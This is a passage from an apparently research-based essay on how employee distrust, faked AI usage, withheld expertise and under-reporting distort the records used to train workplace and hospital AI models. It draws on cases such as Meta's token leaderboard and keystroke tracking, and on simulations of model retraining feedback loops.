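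An employee at Meta built an AI-use leaderboard named "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. Munis (2026) reports that it tracked more than 85,000 employees and gave the top users titles such as "Token Legend". Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Meta took the board down after the press reported on it, but pressure to use AI also came from the company's performance system. 龙 (2026), in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, reports that the system had tracked token use among hundreds of measures, and that some employees equated high use with a good rating.

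In September 2026, Meta changed its policy and told engineers that it would not use token counts or AI adoption dashboards to evaluate their impact. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, a spokesperson called this a clarification and said that labels such as "AI Native" had never played a part in performance reviews, which some employees dispute. WIRED reports that about two dozen laid-off Meta employees cited these labels in a discrimination lawsuit. It also reports that staff say their token use continues to surge as they test a new AI agent. Meta probably wanted to control spending as well as improve measurement. In June it had told staff that internal AI use would cost billions of dollars in 2026 and that it planned token budgets for 2027, according to 张, in *Meta从“催着用AI”变“管着用AI”，扎克伯格承认犯错*.

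Engineers at other companies told *The Pulse*, a newsletter about software engineering, how they raised their AI usage. One at Microsoft, who was fairly new and worried about job security, asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes only to throw them away. At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers the minimum they should spend, at one point $100 on one AI coding tool and $70 on another. Many looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. Salesforce engineers could have done this even if they trusted their employer, simply because they took the stated minimum seriously.

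This wasted money, and it may also have spoiled training data. A long-serving Meta engineer told Gergely that the real purpose of the leaderboard was to produce more records of people working with AI, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. This is one person's guess, but if it is right, the model would be trained on a good deal of junk, because engineers at Meta also said that the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work.

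Shopify seems to have had less trouble, although it celebrated its heaviest users in 2025. Its head of engineering told Gergely that the company renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and cut off access when someone's spending spiked. He also asked top spenders what they were building. Having to explain $1,000 of pointless spending is probably a better deterrent than a new name, but the evidence that it worked comes from the person who ran the system.

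### Using less AI when someone is watching

Workers can have the opposite worry, that using AI will make them look weak. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* with 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, who were paid $10 to categorise images. A worker gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist would review the results, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat the job at double the pay.

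Almog randomly varied what the specialist could see. The specialist saw how many of each worker's final answers were right and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to choose the people who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI help.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy on the images fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though accuracy was the only thing that was supposed to win them the better-paid job. When their reliance was visible, they spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and they did not become more selective about when to follow the AI.

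Some workers also learned that the specialist had been assured of everyone's good record on the platform, but this made no difference. Almog also asked workers which quality they wanted their public feedback to emphasise. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled if the feedback would also show their AI use. Almog concludes that they feared looking unsure of themselves.

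This fits the definition of distrust fairly closely, because the workers expected someone to hold a record against them even though they had been told clearly how it would count. They may have been right. Almog later rehired some of them to rate other workers, with pay that depended only on how accurate those workers would be. On average, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. Their expectations of others matched their own behaviour, so management's promise that AI use will not count against anyone may do little if colleagues still look down on it.

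Both groups had the same AI, but a developer who compared only the acceptance rates would conclude that the second group had a worse one. If the developer then treated each refusal as a sign of a bad recommendation, some correct recommendations would enter the training data as mistakes because a worker had wanted to appear confident.

Surveys struggle to measure hidden AI use, because respondents may hide it from the survey too. Ling and colleagues (2025), whose work Almog cites, found that people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. People have some reason to hide it, since doctors in another study Almog cites thought that colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. Surveys in which workers admit to sabotaging AI have a similar weakness.

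When some employees hide their AI use and others fake it, a company can count its users correctly and still underestimate how much AI helps. Suppose AI raises an employee's output from 10 tasks a day to 12, and 100 employees use it while 100 do not. If 25 of the users hide it and 25 of the non-users run pointless prompts to look modern, the company still counts 100 users and 100 non-users, so its adoption figure is right. But its "users" now average 11.5 tasks a day and its "non-users" 10.5. The company would measure a gain of one task a day, half of what AI really adds.

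## Expertise withheld from AI systems that learn from workers

Employees who hide their use of AI mislead their employer about how much it helps. Others keep their expertise out of the records because an AI could learn it. That expertise is valuable to the employer. Ekelhart and colleagues cite the introduction of an AI assistant among more than 5,000 customer support workers. The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful workers, and productivity rose by 15% on average, with novices and lower-skilled workers gaining most.

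Suppose a customer who has lost her job asks for more time to pay, and the AI assistant drafts a refusal. An experienced agent rewrites the reply because she knows of an approved exception for hardship. In Ekelhart and colleagues' version of this example, her correction helps train the next assistant. The company can delete the correction while it is a separate entry in a log. After training, the model retains it only as a slight change in its internal numbers, mixed with changes from everyone else's data, and no current method can reliably remove one person's contribution. An agent who doubts the company's intentions therefore has to act before she shares anything, because she probably can't take it back later.

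An experienced agent could withhold her expertise from the assistant and still do all her work. If the assistant drafts a refusal and she copies it into an email and corrects it there, the customer gets the right answer, but the log shows the original refusal as if she had accepted it.

### Why a worker might hide half of what they know

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models this decision with one firm and several workers over two periods. In each period, the firm and each worker agree on a wage, and the worker then decides how much knowledge to put into the job. More knowledge raises output.

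Workers withhold expertise because of two limits on contracts. The firm cannot tie the wage to what a worker reveals, because it doesn't know what the worker knows. Neither side can commit in the first period to a wage for the second. Between the periods, the firm trains an AI on whatever the workers revealed. If wage talks then break down, the AI can do some of the work, so workers can bargain only over what they add beyond what it can do.

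The second-period wage is γ × (θ − α(k)), or zero if that is negative. Here θ is the worker's full output, k is the knowledge they revealed in the first period, α(k) is what the AI can produce from that knowledge, and γ is the worker's share of any gain from reaching an agreement. Revealing more knowledge in the first period increases what the AI can produce and lowers the worker's second-period wage.

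In a simple example, one worker can produce 100 in each period and gets half of any gain. The AI can replace 60% of what the worker revealed. The worker can hide up to half of their knowledge without effort. Without AI, each side gets 50 per period, or 100 in all.

Suppose for now that the first wage is half the output the firm expects. If the firm expects the worker to share everything, it pays 50. A worwho does share everything then faces an AI that can produce 60, which leaves 40 to bargain over and a second wage of 20. If the worker hides half, the AI can produce only 30, and the second wage is 35. Hiding therefore raises the second wage by 15. But a worker who hides half produces only 50, so once the firm expects hiding, it lowers the first wage to 25.

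| Situation | Worker gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| Firm expects openness, worker shares everything | 50 + 20 = 70 | 50 + 80 = 130 |
| Firm expects openness, worker hides half | 50 + 35 = 85 | 0 + 65 = 65 |
| Firm expects hiding, worker hides half | 25 + 35 = 60 | 25 + 65 = 90 |

Only the first and last rows can persist, and both sides do worse in the last one.

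This simplifies the first wage. In Cullen and colleagues' full model, both sides look ahead when they set it, so the firm pays extra for data that will strengthen its position later. If the firm expected the worker to be open, it would pay 80 up front, and each side would end with 100. But the worker would have the 80 before deciding what to reveal, and would still gain 15 by hiding half. When the firm foresees this, it pays 40, and each side ends with 75. The split differs from the table's, but the total loss is still 50, the output the worker held back in the first period.

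The AI in this example never does any work, because the worker is always more productive. It matters only as a threat in the wage talks. A better AI might raise output enough to make up for the loss. Cullen and colleagues prove that everyone loses in an extreme case, where hiding expertise is free, workers can hide all of it, and the AI never outperforms any of them. Workers then reveal nothing in the first period, so the AI has nothing to learn from.

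Real workers cannot go that far, and hiding usually takes some effort. If hiding half cost the worker in the example more than 15, they would share everything. Someone who retires next month has no second wage to protect, so their records might be more complete than those of a colleague with twenty years to go.

A worker's decision to withhold expertise also depends on what colleagues do. Suppose the AI copies the best worker it has seen. If one of two equally skilled workers has already shown it everything, the other loses nothing more by doing the same and avoids the trouble of hiding. If the first worker hides half, the second also benefits from hiding. A team can therefore settle into either sharing or hiding. Gaps in the data are then unlikely to be random, and one site might document its work thoroughly while another with the same skills writes down very little.

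The worker in this model is right to distrust the firm. A promise not to train AI on the records would return both sides to 100, provided the worker had grounds to believe it. Better training or a friendlier announcement would not change the calculation.

### Selling data alone or together

Cullen and colleagues also consider what would happen if workers owned the data about their work. When there is only one worker, ownership removes the reason to hide expertise, because the firm loses the data along with the worker if the second wage talks fail.

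Individual ownership works much less well when there are several similar workers. Suppose there are three, each able to produce 100, and the AI learns from the best recording it has. If one worker refuses to sell, the AI can still learn just as much from the other two recordings and produce 60, so each worker bargains over the remaining 40 and gets 20. Over both periods each gets 70, the same as if the firm had owned the data and everyone had shared it. Each sale weakens the other sellers' bargaining position, and no seller has a reason to take that into account.

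If the three workers bargain as a union, and the firm loses all their data when talks fail, the AI is no longer a threat. The table gives each worker's total over the two periods. The last column assumes an AI that can produce 120 per job, more than the workers it learned from.

| Who controls the data | AI can produce 60 per job | AI can produce 120 per job |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there is no AI | 100 | 100 |
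| Each worker separately | 70 | 50 |
| All the workers together | 100 | 110 |

The firm does well under individual ownership, getting 130 per worker if the AI can produce 60 and 170 if it can produce 120. Under collective ownership, it gets the same as the workers.

In the model, both kinds of ownership produce equally good data, because nobody hides anything under either. Workers on 50 would keep sharing, since one person's silence would make no difference. In a real company, they might well look for a way to stop sharing together, as the French hospital doctors did when they stopped coding. The model also assumes that the union has no internal disputes. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that some workers' data is worth far more than others', which could cause a lot of conflict over how to divide the money.

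Workers seem to prefer individual ownership. In a survey for the 2025 draft, which the economists marked as preliminary, about 70% of respondents favoured it according to the text, but 63.8% according to the chart. About 46% supported collective ownership, and about the same share supported a ban on using work data to develop AI. Most would not accept a pay cut to get the policy they preferred.

### Turning down ten dollars

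Cullen and colleagues also tested whether people hold back when told that AI systems can learn from their data. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises the experiment, which appears in the March 2026 version of the team's paper. The 971 participants came from Prolific, a platform where people take surveys for money. Half watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey responses. The others watched an equivalent video that left this out.

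The researchers then offered participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Those who had seen the explanation were more likely to refuse (41%, compared with 25% of the others) and less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing wage.

The researchers assigned the videos at random, so the explanation almost certainly caused the difference. But a quarter of people turned the money down without it, so about six in ten refusals in the informed group would probably have happened anyway, perhaps for reasons of privacy. Some of the remaining refusals may have come from people who wanted a higher price after learning that their data was valuable. A person who turns down a researcher's $10 also risks much less than an employee who turns down a manager.

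The 2025 draft reports on a different sample of 1,039 full-time American workers, who answered questions mainly about their own employers. Workers who were given the explanation scored 35% higher on an overall measure of unwillingness to share knowledge. The clearest effect was on their willingness to write detailed documentation. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could have been due to chance. All these answers describe what people thought they would do.

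Respondents to that survey also made a real decision about whether researchers could use their answers from that day to develop AI. Nearly everyone agreed, and the explanation lowered agreement by only about 3%. The question, the offer and the sample had all changed by the 2026 version, so its larger effect does not mean that workers had grown more suspicious.

Participants also named a price for a 100-minute survey meant to train an AI to answer as they would. The informed group asked for about $13 more than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers said they might use someone else's data if the price was too high, the gap shrank to about $4. The smaller gap is roughly what one would expect if people understood how replaceable their data was.

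The survey gives some idea of how much expertise employers could lose. In areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, more than 80% of participants said they had expertise that their company's documents did not contain. Most had not thought much about where their data might go, and before the video only 9.5% correctly answered all three questions about the role of human data in AI. Existing records therefore come largely from people who had no particular reason to be careful. If staff become more guarded as they learn more, later records will contain less detail.

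### What professionals would share with a colleague

A worker may be reluctant to share expertise with anyone, so it helps to compare an AI with a human recipient. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 61 professionals in human resources, management, sales and marketing. Each worked through a simulated problem from their own field. Sales staff, for instance, dealt with a customer who wanted a larger discount than they were authorized to give. Participants explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model then turned all this into a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for similar tasks, which participants could correct.

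Finally, participants decided whether an organisation could keep the material for reuse. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that other professionals would use it, and the rest that AI systems would. Thirty of 31 people (97%) agreed to reuse by humans, and 23 of 30 (77%) agreed to reuse by AI.

A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.026), but it depends on eight refusals in total. If one more person in the AI group had agreed, the result would have narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Participants also decided whether to contribute to an actual repository, with broadly similar results. This makes it less likely that they were only role-playing, but it is not independent evidence because the same people made both decisions.

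Their reasons included both kinds of distrust. Five people in the AI group worried about professional replacement, compared with one in the other group. The AI group also expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them, rating this loss 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.10 in the other group. Others doubted that the AI could do the job. One thought the extracted skill would suit simple conversations "but not anything that requires interpreting nuance". Song and colleagues did not specify whether the AI would train on the material, look it up or act on it, so participants may have had different uses in mind when they refused.

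Those who agreed to share left out much the same material whether AI or people were going to use it. In the AI group, 65% released their conversations with simulated coworkers, compared with 63% in the human group. Between 87% and 90% of both groups released their written reasoning and finished work. People considered the conversations too personal or too easy to misread out of context. Keeping conversations out of an AI's training data is therefore not necessarily a sign that staff distrust AI. The omission may still matter, because the simulated coworkers were there to draw out practical knowledge that people might not write down unprompted.

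Participants could refuse without penalty, which is unusual at work. Cullen and colleagues cite an OECD survey of employers in which 90% of the American firms that collected data by monitoring staff said workers could not opt out. Employees at such firms who want to protect their expertise may be able to do so only in less visible ways, such as moving a conversation off the company's chat system.

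### When people know they are teaching an AI

People may also change their behaviour during AI training when they have nothing to protect. Participants in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything after a rejection. Some participants learned that their choices would train an AI to make offers.

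Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) describes five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, involving sums of $1 to $6. People who thought they were training an AI held out more often for a fair share, even when this cost them money and they would not benefit from the training. An AI that learned from them would overestimate how often people normally reject a low offer.

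On the available evidence, this is not distrust. The researchers did not ask about motives, and Kool suggested that the experiment might have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. But it means that people may not behave naturally while training an AI, even when they want to help it. A nurse who wants an AI to learn good practice might chart more carefully than usual while it is learning, and the AI would then rely on details that ordinary records lack.

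Participants who had trained the AI remained stricter when they played again, even after learning that their answers would no longer be used. If a company ended a recording programme and then collected new data for comparison, the old programme could therefore still affect that data.

A follow-up, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), tested whether telling people about AI training is enough to change what they do. In the first of two experiments, some participants could choose whether to contribute their data and whether to read how it would train the AI. Most agreed to contribute, and most did not read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers, but because they had chosen to read it, they may already have cared more about fairness. In the second experiment, a longer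 explanation did not hold people's attention for longer than a short one, or change their behaviour more.

A consent form can therefore leave a company with data from two groups who behave differently, and the company cannot tell from the signatures who belongs to which. The proportions could also change quickly at work, where a notice that everyone clicked through in January might have no effect until a colleague explains it in March.

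### The tracking dispute at Meta

Some Meta staff were already running up token counts to look keen on AI when the company announced its Model Capability Initiative in April 2026. The programme would log employees' keystrokes and mouse activity to train AI models. According to an internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), models still lacked basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) reports that Meta said it would not use the data for any other purpose.

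At first employees could not opt out. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build AI that could replace them. Both worries fit the definition of distrust of an employer, though the first is partly about competence, since even a well-meaning company can lose a file of passwords.

A petition against the programme had more than 1,500 signatures by early June and later passed 1,800. The protesters wanted Meta to scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever". Meta made some concessions in a memo that was seen by the BBC and is described by Toohey. Staff could pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. TechRadar's *'We have heard your concerns'* (Hale, 2026) judged it unlikely that Meta would grant every request for a permanent exclusion.

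The protest had won the half-hour breaks, but Meta halted the collection in late June because an engineer had discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported the pause on 22 June, and TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) likewise links it to the exposure. Meta might have fixed the access settings and continued if nobody had been protesting, but the reports do not show whether it would have.

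The exposure largely confirmed employees' worries about sensitive information, but it is not evidence either way about whether Meta meant to replace anyone. In mid-September, Business Standard reported that the programme was still suspended two months after the halt. Meta had not cancelled it, and indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. The company had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on it.

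Employees objected under their own names, so Meta knew it had a problem and roughly how large it was, and none of these accounts describes anyone faking clicks. The concessions would still have affected the data. If employees paused the tracking for sensitive tasks, as Meta intended, the recordings from June would contain few examples of anyone handling passwords or personal documents, and an AI trained on them would have had little practice at tasks where a mistake could do the most harm. A voluntary programme would record only people who did not mind being tracked, and they may work differently from the people who signed the petition.

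### Documents that only look complete

An employer can also ask for expertise directly. Song and colleagues mention COLLEAGUE.SKILL, which uses a person's workplace materials to turn their practices and rules of thumb into instructions an AI can follow. Some workers in China have responded to this kind of extraction, often called distillation, with "anti-distillation" tools, which rewrite a document so that it still looks thorough but lacks the details that made it useful.

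A mechanic might first write that if pump 4 leaks after a cold start, it is best to wait ten minutes because the seal usually closes as it warms up, then replace this with advice to assess leaks in light of operating conditions. The new sentence is true, so this is withholding rather than miscoding. But it is harder to notice than an empty field, and a manager who checks only that the document exists and is long enough will miss it.

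It is difficult to judge whether such a tool works by reading its output. A proper test would give the same AI the same repair problems twice, once with the original note and once with the rewritten one. The difference in performance might be small on general problems, since current models can already answer many general questions about pumps, and large on problems peculiar to pump 4. The test should also include an ordinary note written in a hurry. If that note helped the AI no more than the rewritten one did, the tool would be withholding no more than a busy mechanic leaves out by accident.

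An employer could check its documents the same way, by testing how many of last month's faults an AI could diagnose from the notes alone. A poor result would not prove that workers had hidden anything. The mechanics at Alstom left out their findings because they saw no point in the extra detail, long before anyone proposed to train an AI on their notes.

### What counts as sabotage

In a survey sponsored by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, 29% of employees admitted to "sabotage" of their employer's AI plans. The definition included using AI tools that the employer had not approved, so the figure does not show how many workers deliberately spoil data.

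An employee who pastes a difficult letter into an unapproved chatbot may be breaking a rule and putting a client's privacy at risk, but plainly wants to use AI and may find the approved tool worse. If 20 of every 29 people who admitted to sabotage had done only this, the share who had tried to make the AI fail would be at most 9%. The headline figure would be the same if all 29 had entered false data.

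The sponsor sells AI to employers, so it can use worker resistance to argue that they should buy better tools or more help with introducing them. This is a reason to look closely at the choice of the word "sabotage", though it does not make the answers false. Some employees who had corrupted data may also have kept quiet about it.

Workers who use unapproved AI tools keep expertise from their employer, whatever their motive. In Cullen and colleagues' 2025 sample, 60% of workers said their AI history outside work accounts contained information relevant to their jobs. If an employee spends an hour correcting a personal chatbot's draft of a contract, the employer gets a good contract, but its own assistant can't learn from the corrections. Surveys would be more useful if researchers asked separately about false entries, omissions and unapproved tools, and about workers' reasons for each.

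## How distorted records produce wrong predictions

How much false or missing entries harm a model depends more on which cases they affect than on workers' reasons for them. A hospital can still train a fairly useful model if nurses leave out two in five medication errors on every ward. But if they leave out most of the errors on one ward and none on the next, the model's predictions may lead the hospital to send help to the wrong ward.

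### Errors that affect every patient equally

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will suffer a medication error on a given day, so that a pharmacist can check their drugs first. Its labels come from the error reports that nurses file. Let *m* be the share of real errors that nobody records, and *f* the share of error-free patient-days for which someone records an error anyway. For patients with the same true risk,

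recorded risk = (1 − *m*) × true risk + *f* × (1 − true risk).

The first part covers real errors that nurses report, and the second covers false reports. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version in which *m* and *f* can vary from case to case. The table assumes that *m* is 40% and *f* is 2% for everyone.

| True risk | Recorded risk |
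|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 31% |

Suppose *m* is the share of real errors that go unrecorded and *f* is the share of error-free cases recorded as errors. Recorded risk then equals *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*) × true risk, so it ranks patients in the right order as long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1, every patient has the same recorded risk and the model can learn nothing. Above 1, the order reverses. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites an earlier proof that, when the noise is constant, the model that ranks cases best on the bad labels also ranks them best on clean ones. A real hospital would need more data to find that model, because it has fewer genuine errors to learn from.

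However, the probabilities are wrong, with low risks scored too high and high risks too low. Among patients with a true risk of 1%, about three quarters of the recorded errors never happened. A patient whose true risk is 20% scores only 13.6%, so a pharmacist who visits everyone scoring at least 20% would miss that patient. Only patients with a true risk above about 31% reach the threshold. Menon and colleagues show that when *m* and *f* are equal, 50% is the only threshold that selects the same patients as the true risks would, and a hospital would rarely wait for a risk that high before acting.

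The ranking can also stay intact despite some uneven errors, such as when people mislabel borderline cases more often than clear ones. Distrust is unlikely to produce that pattern, because distrust depends on who is recording and for whom.

### Two wards with the same number of errors

Suppose wards A and B each have 250 medication errors in 5,000 patient-days, a true rate of 5%. Nurses on A trust their manager and record all 250. Nurses on B expect their manager to hold the reports against them, and record 100. Nobody on either ward reports an error that didn't happen, so *f* is zero on both, and *m* is zero on A and 60% on B. The recorded rate is 5% on A and 2% on B, so B looks safer.

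A patient on ward B with a true risk of 10% has a recorded risk of 4%, and so ranks below a patient on ward A with a true risk of 5%. The ward A patient ranks above everyone on ward B whose true risk is under 12.5%. The order within each ward is still correct, so a nurse on ward B who looked only at her own ward's list would notice nothing odd.

The model can make this mistake only if its inputs reveal which ward a patient is on. If the wards had the same mix of patients and the developer removed every trace of the ward, the model would learn from pooled records with 30% of the errors missing for every kind of patient. It would estimate the average risk at 3.5% instead of 5% but rank patients correctly. Such traces are hard to remove. If B is a surgical ward, deleting its name does little to hide it, because nearly every patient there has a surgical procedure code.

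Developers normally test a model on records held back from training, which have the same gaps as the training records. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 patient-days, with a true error risk of 5% on A and 10% on B. There were 50 errors on A and 100 on B, but the records show 50 and 40. The table gives the ranking scores of two simple models (guessing would score 0.5).

| Model | Score against what happened | Score against the records |
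|---|---|---|
| Ranks patients on B higher, correctly | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Ranks patients on A higher, wrongly | 0.41 | 0.53 |

A developer who had only the records would choose the wrong model. Checking its probabilities against the records wouldn't help, because it would predict a 4% risk for these patients on B and the records would show errors on 4% of their days.

Testing against incomplete records can also make a good model look bad. Suppose a model raises 400 alerts on B over the 5,000 patient-days, and 200 of them are right. Nurses recorded only 80 of those 200 errors, so the model's measured precision, the share of its alerts that were right, is 20% instead of 50%. Its sensitivity, the share of errors it caught, still measures 80%, because it caught 80 of the 100 recorded errors and 200 of the 250 real ones. The developer would probably conclude that the model raises too many false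 alarms on B and set a higher alert threshold there, so the ward that reports least would also get fewer warnings.

### Edmondson's eight hospital units

Some evidence suggests that wards do differ in this way. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 study in which Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected better-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors. Over six months, independent investigators reviewed charts daily, made visits and collected confidential written reports in eight randomly chosen units at two teaching hospitals. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days across the units, counting errors that harmed patients and those that could have.

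Edmondson compared these rates with survey answers from 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists. The more highly staff rated their nurse manager's coaching, the more errors the investigators had found in the unit. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit.

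Well-led units might have made more errors or just reported more of them. Edmondson separated the errors by how they had come to light. The rate of errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that chart review also found, the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance with only eight units. This favours the reporting explanation, because chart review should have shown a clearer link if well-led units had really made many more errors. Edmondson acknowledged, however, that the study could not separate actual errors from detected ones. If all eight units had the same true error rate, the investigators found at least ten times as large a share of the errors in the unit with the highest detected rate as in the unit with the lowest.

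The evidence that distrust caused the difference is weaker. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". But when staff rated whether mistakes in their unit were held against them, the correlation between their answers and the error rates was only 0.44, too weak to rule out chance.

A later review, *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, covered six studies of medication errors, four of which linked positive attitudes to safety with fewer errors. Some of these studies relied on nurses' own accounts of how often errors happened, which nurses in a fearful unit might also understate. This result and the earlier finding can both be true, because a ward with a good safety culture may make fewer errors and also record more of those it makes. For example, if it makes 150 errors and records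 90% of them, its records show 135, while a fearful ward that makes 250 and records 40% shows 100.

*Relationships between nurse managers' work activities, nurses' job satisfaction, patient satisfaction* found even larger gaps between hospitals. Two recorded nearly 10 and 15 times as many medication errors as a third. Units whose managers spent more time planning and evaluating also recorded more errors. A model that treated these figures as true error rates would rate the third hospital as far safer, but its staff may just have recorded fewer of their errors.

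### How the gap can grow

Suppose the hospital divides 70 hours of pharmacists' time a week between wards A and B in proportion to their recorded errors. In the first year the records show 250 errors on A and 100 on B, so A gets 50 hours and B gets 20. With accurate records, each ward would have got 35. Then suppose the extra help prevents some errors on A, while errors on B increase. Nurses on B also decide that reporting only brings them trouble, and report even less.

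| Year and ward | Real errors | Recorded errors | Pharmacists' hours that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, A | 250 | 250 | 50 |
| Year 1, B | 250 | 100 | 20 |
| Year 2, A | 200 | 200 | 56 |
| Year 2, B | 300 | 50 | 14 |

In the second year, B has 50% more errors than A but gets a quarter as many hours. A model retrained on that year's records would estimate B's risk at 1%, when the true risk is 6%.

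Distrust of the managers can lead to distrust of the tool. If the hospital announces that only one in five alerts on B is correct, nurses there will have an official figure to justify ignoring the alerts, even though half were right. They may not realise that missing reports caused the low figure.

The loop could also lead to over-reporting. If nurses on B learn that reports bring pharmacists, they may report everything or even exaggerate, as wards do when they adjust their entries to reach a staffing threshold. The numbers in the table are invented. Nobody seems to have measured how much a bad prediction lowers the quality of the next year's records.

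### Retraining when everyone records honestly

A related loop can distort predictions even when nobody enters anything false. If staff act on a correct warning of death and save the patient, the record shows a very ill patient who survived, much as a sepsis alert looks false when treatment works. A new model trained on many such records will underestimate the danger to patients who look very ill. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using the records of 130,000 patients. They trained a model on one period, changed some outcomes in the next period as if staff had acted on its warnings, and retrained it.

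In one simulated experiment, staff prevented a death in only 5% of the cases where the model had correctly predicted one. After one round of retraining, the model's ranking score fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classed as low-risk, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Saved patients may not explain the whole drop, because the simulation also represented neglect by changing the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly classed as low-risk. In the final version of the study, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

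One model can also damage the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a warning for kidney injury. Of the 1,074 deaths in the data for a later mortality model, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When the simulated warning was effective in half of the cases it correctly flagged, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the training data. The mortality model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, even though no hospital had used that model.

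A study at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto found much less damage. The hospital has used a model called CHARTwatch since 2020 to warn of patients getting worse on medical wards. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. They estimated that about 10% of correct alerts prevented a bad outcome. When they simulated retraining with that figure, each round lowered the model's ranking score by less than 2%, although the losses added up. The two simulations used different patients and assumptions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

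A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly classes an intensive care patient as terminally ill. Clinicians switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. In simulations where clinicians acted on every false alarm, models got worse with each update, while their scores against the recorded outcomes could look stable or improve.

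Clinicians who are sceptical of the model can limit this. In one simulation, a model wrongly flagged 20% of the patients who were not dying, but clinicians acted on only half of these false alarms, chosen at random. That model held up noticeably better than one that wrongly flagged 10% when clinicians acted on every alarm. In Toronto, clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. Distrust of a tool may therefore keep some of its mistakes out of later data, as long as clinicians override the tool openly and accurately record what happens afterwards.

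The usual quality measures can miss the damage. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of the same kind of loop, reports that the ranking score is misleading in these conditions and that the rate of false alarms is a more reliable warning sign. On ward B that rate would mislead too, because nobody recorded the errors behind the 120 correct alerts, so those alerts would count as false alarms.

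Some proposed repairs depend on honest records. Colacci and colleagues tried removing every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert might have saved them, and found that this may help. On ward B, this would remove 320 of the 400 alerts. An error followed each of the remaining 80, so the next model would learn that an alert is always right. Adam and colleagues had the most success on hospital data by leaving out all cases the model had flagged. On ward B, that would delete 80 of the 100 recorded errors.

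Retraining can improve a model's predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Over six simulated years, retraining it every six months raised its average ranking score from 0.875 to 0.893. The simulation replayed old data, so presumably no clinician had acted on the predictions. It also helps that hospitals almost always know whether they have admitted someone. *Model Updating After Interventions Paradoxically Introduces Bias* explains why results can differ once people act on a score. Their actions change what happens to patients, so a new score fitted to those outcomes gives the wrong probabilities when it replaces the old one.

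### Records that suit only one algorithm

Adjusted records can work well for years and then fail when the employer changes the software. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) analyses this mathematically as a game between a platform and a user who knows how its algorithm works.

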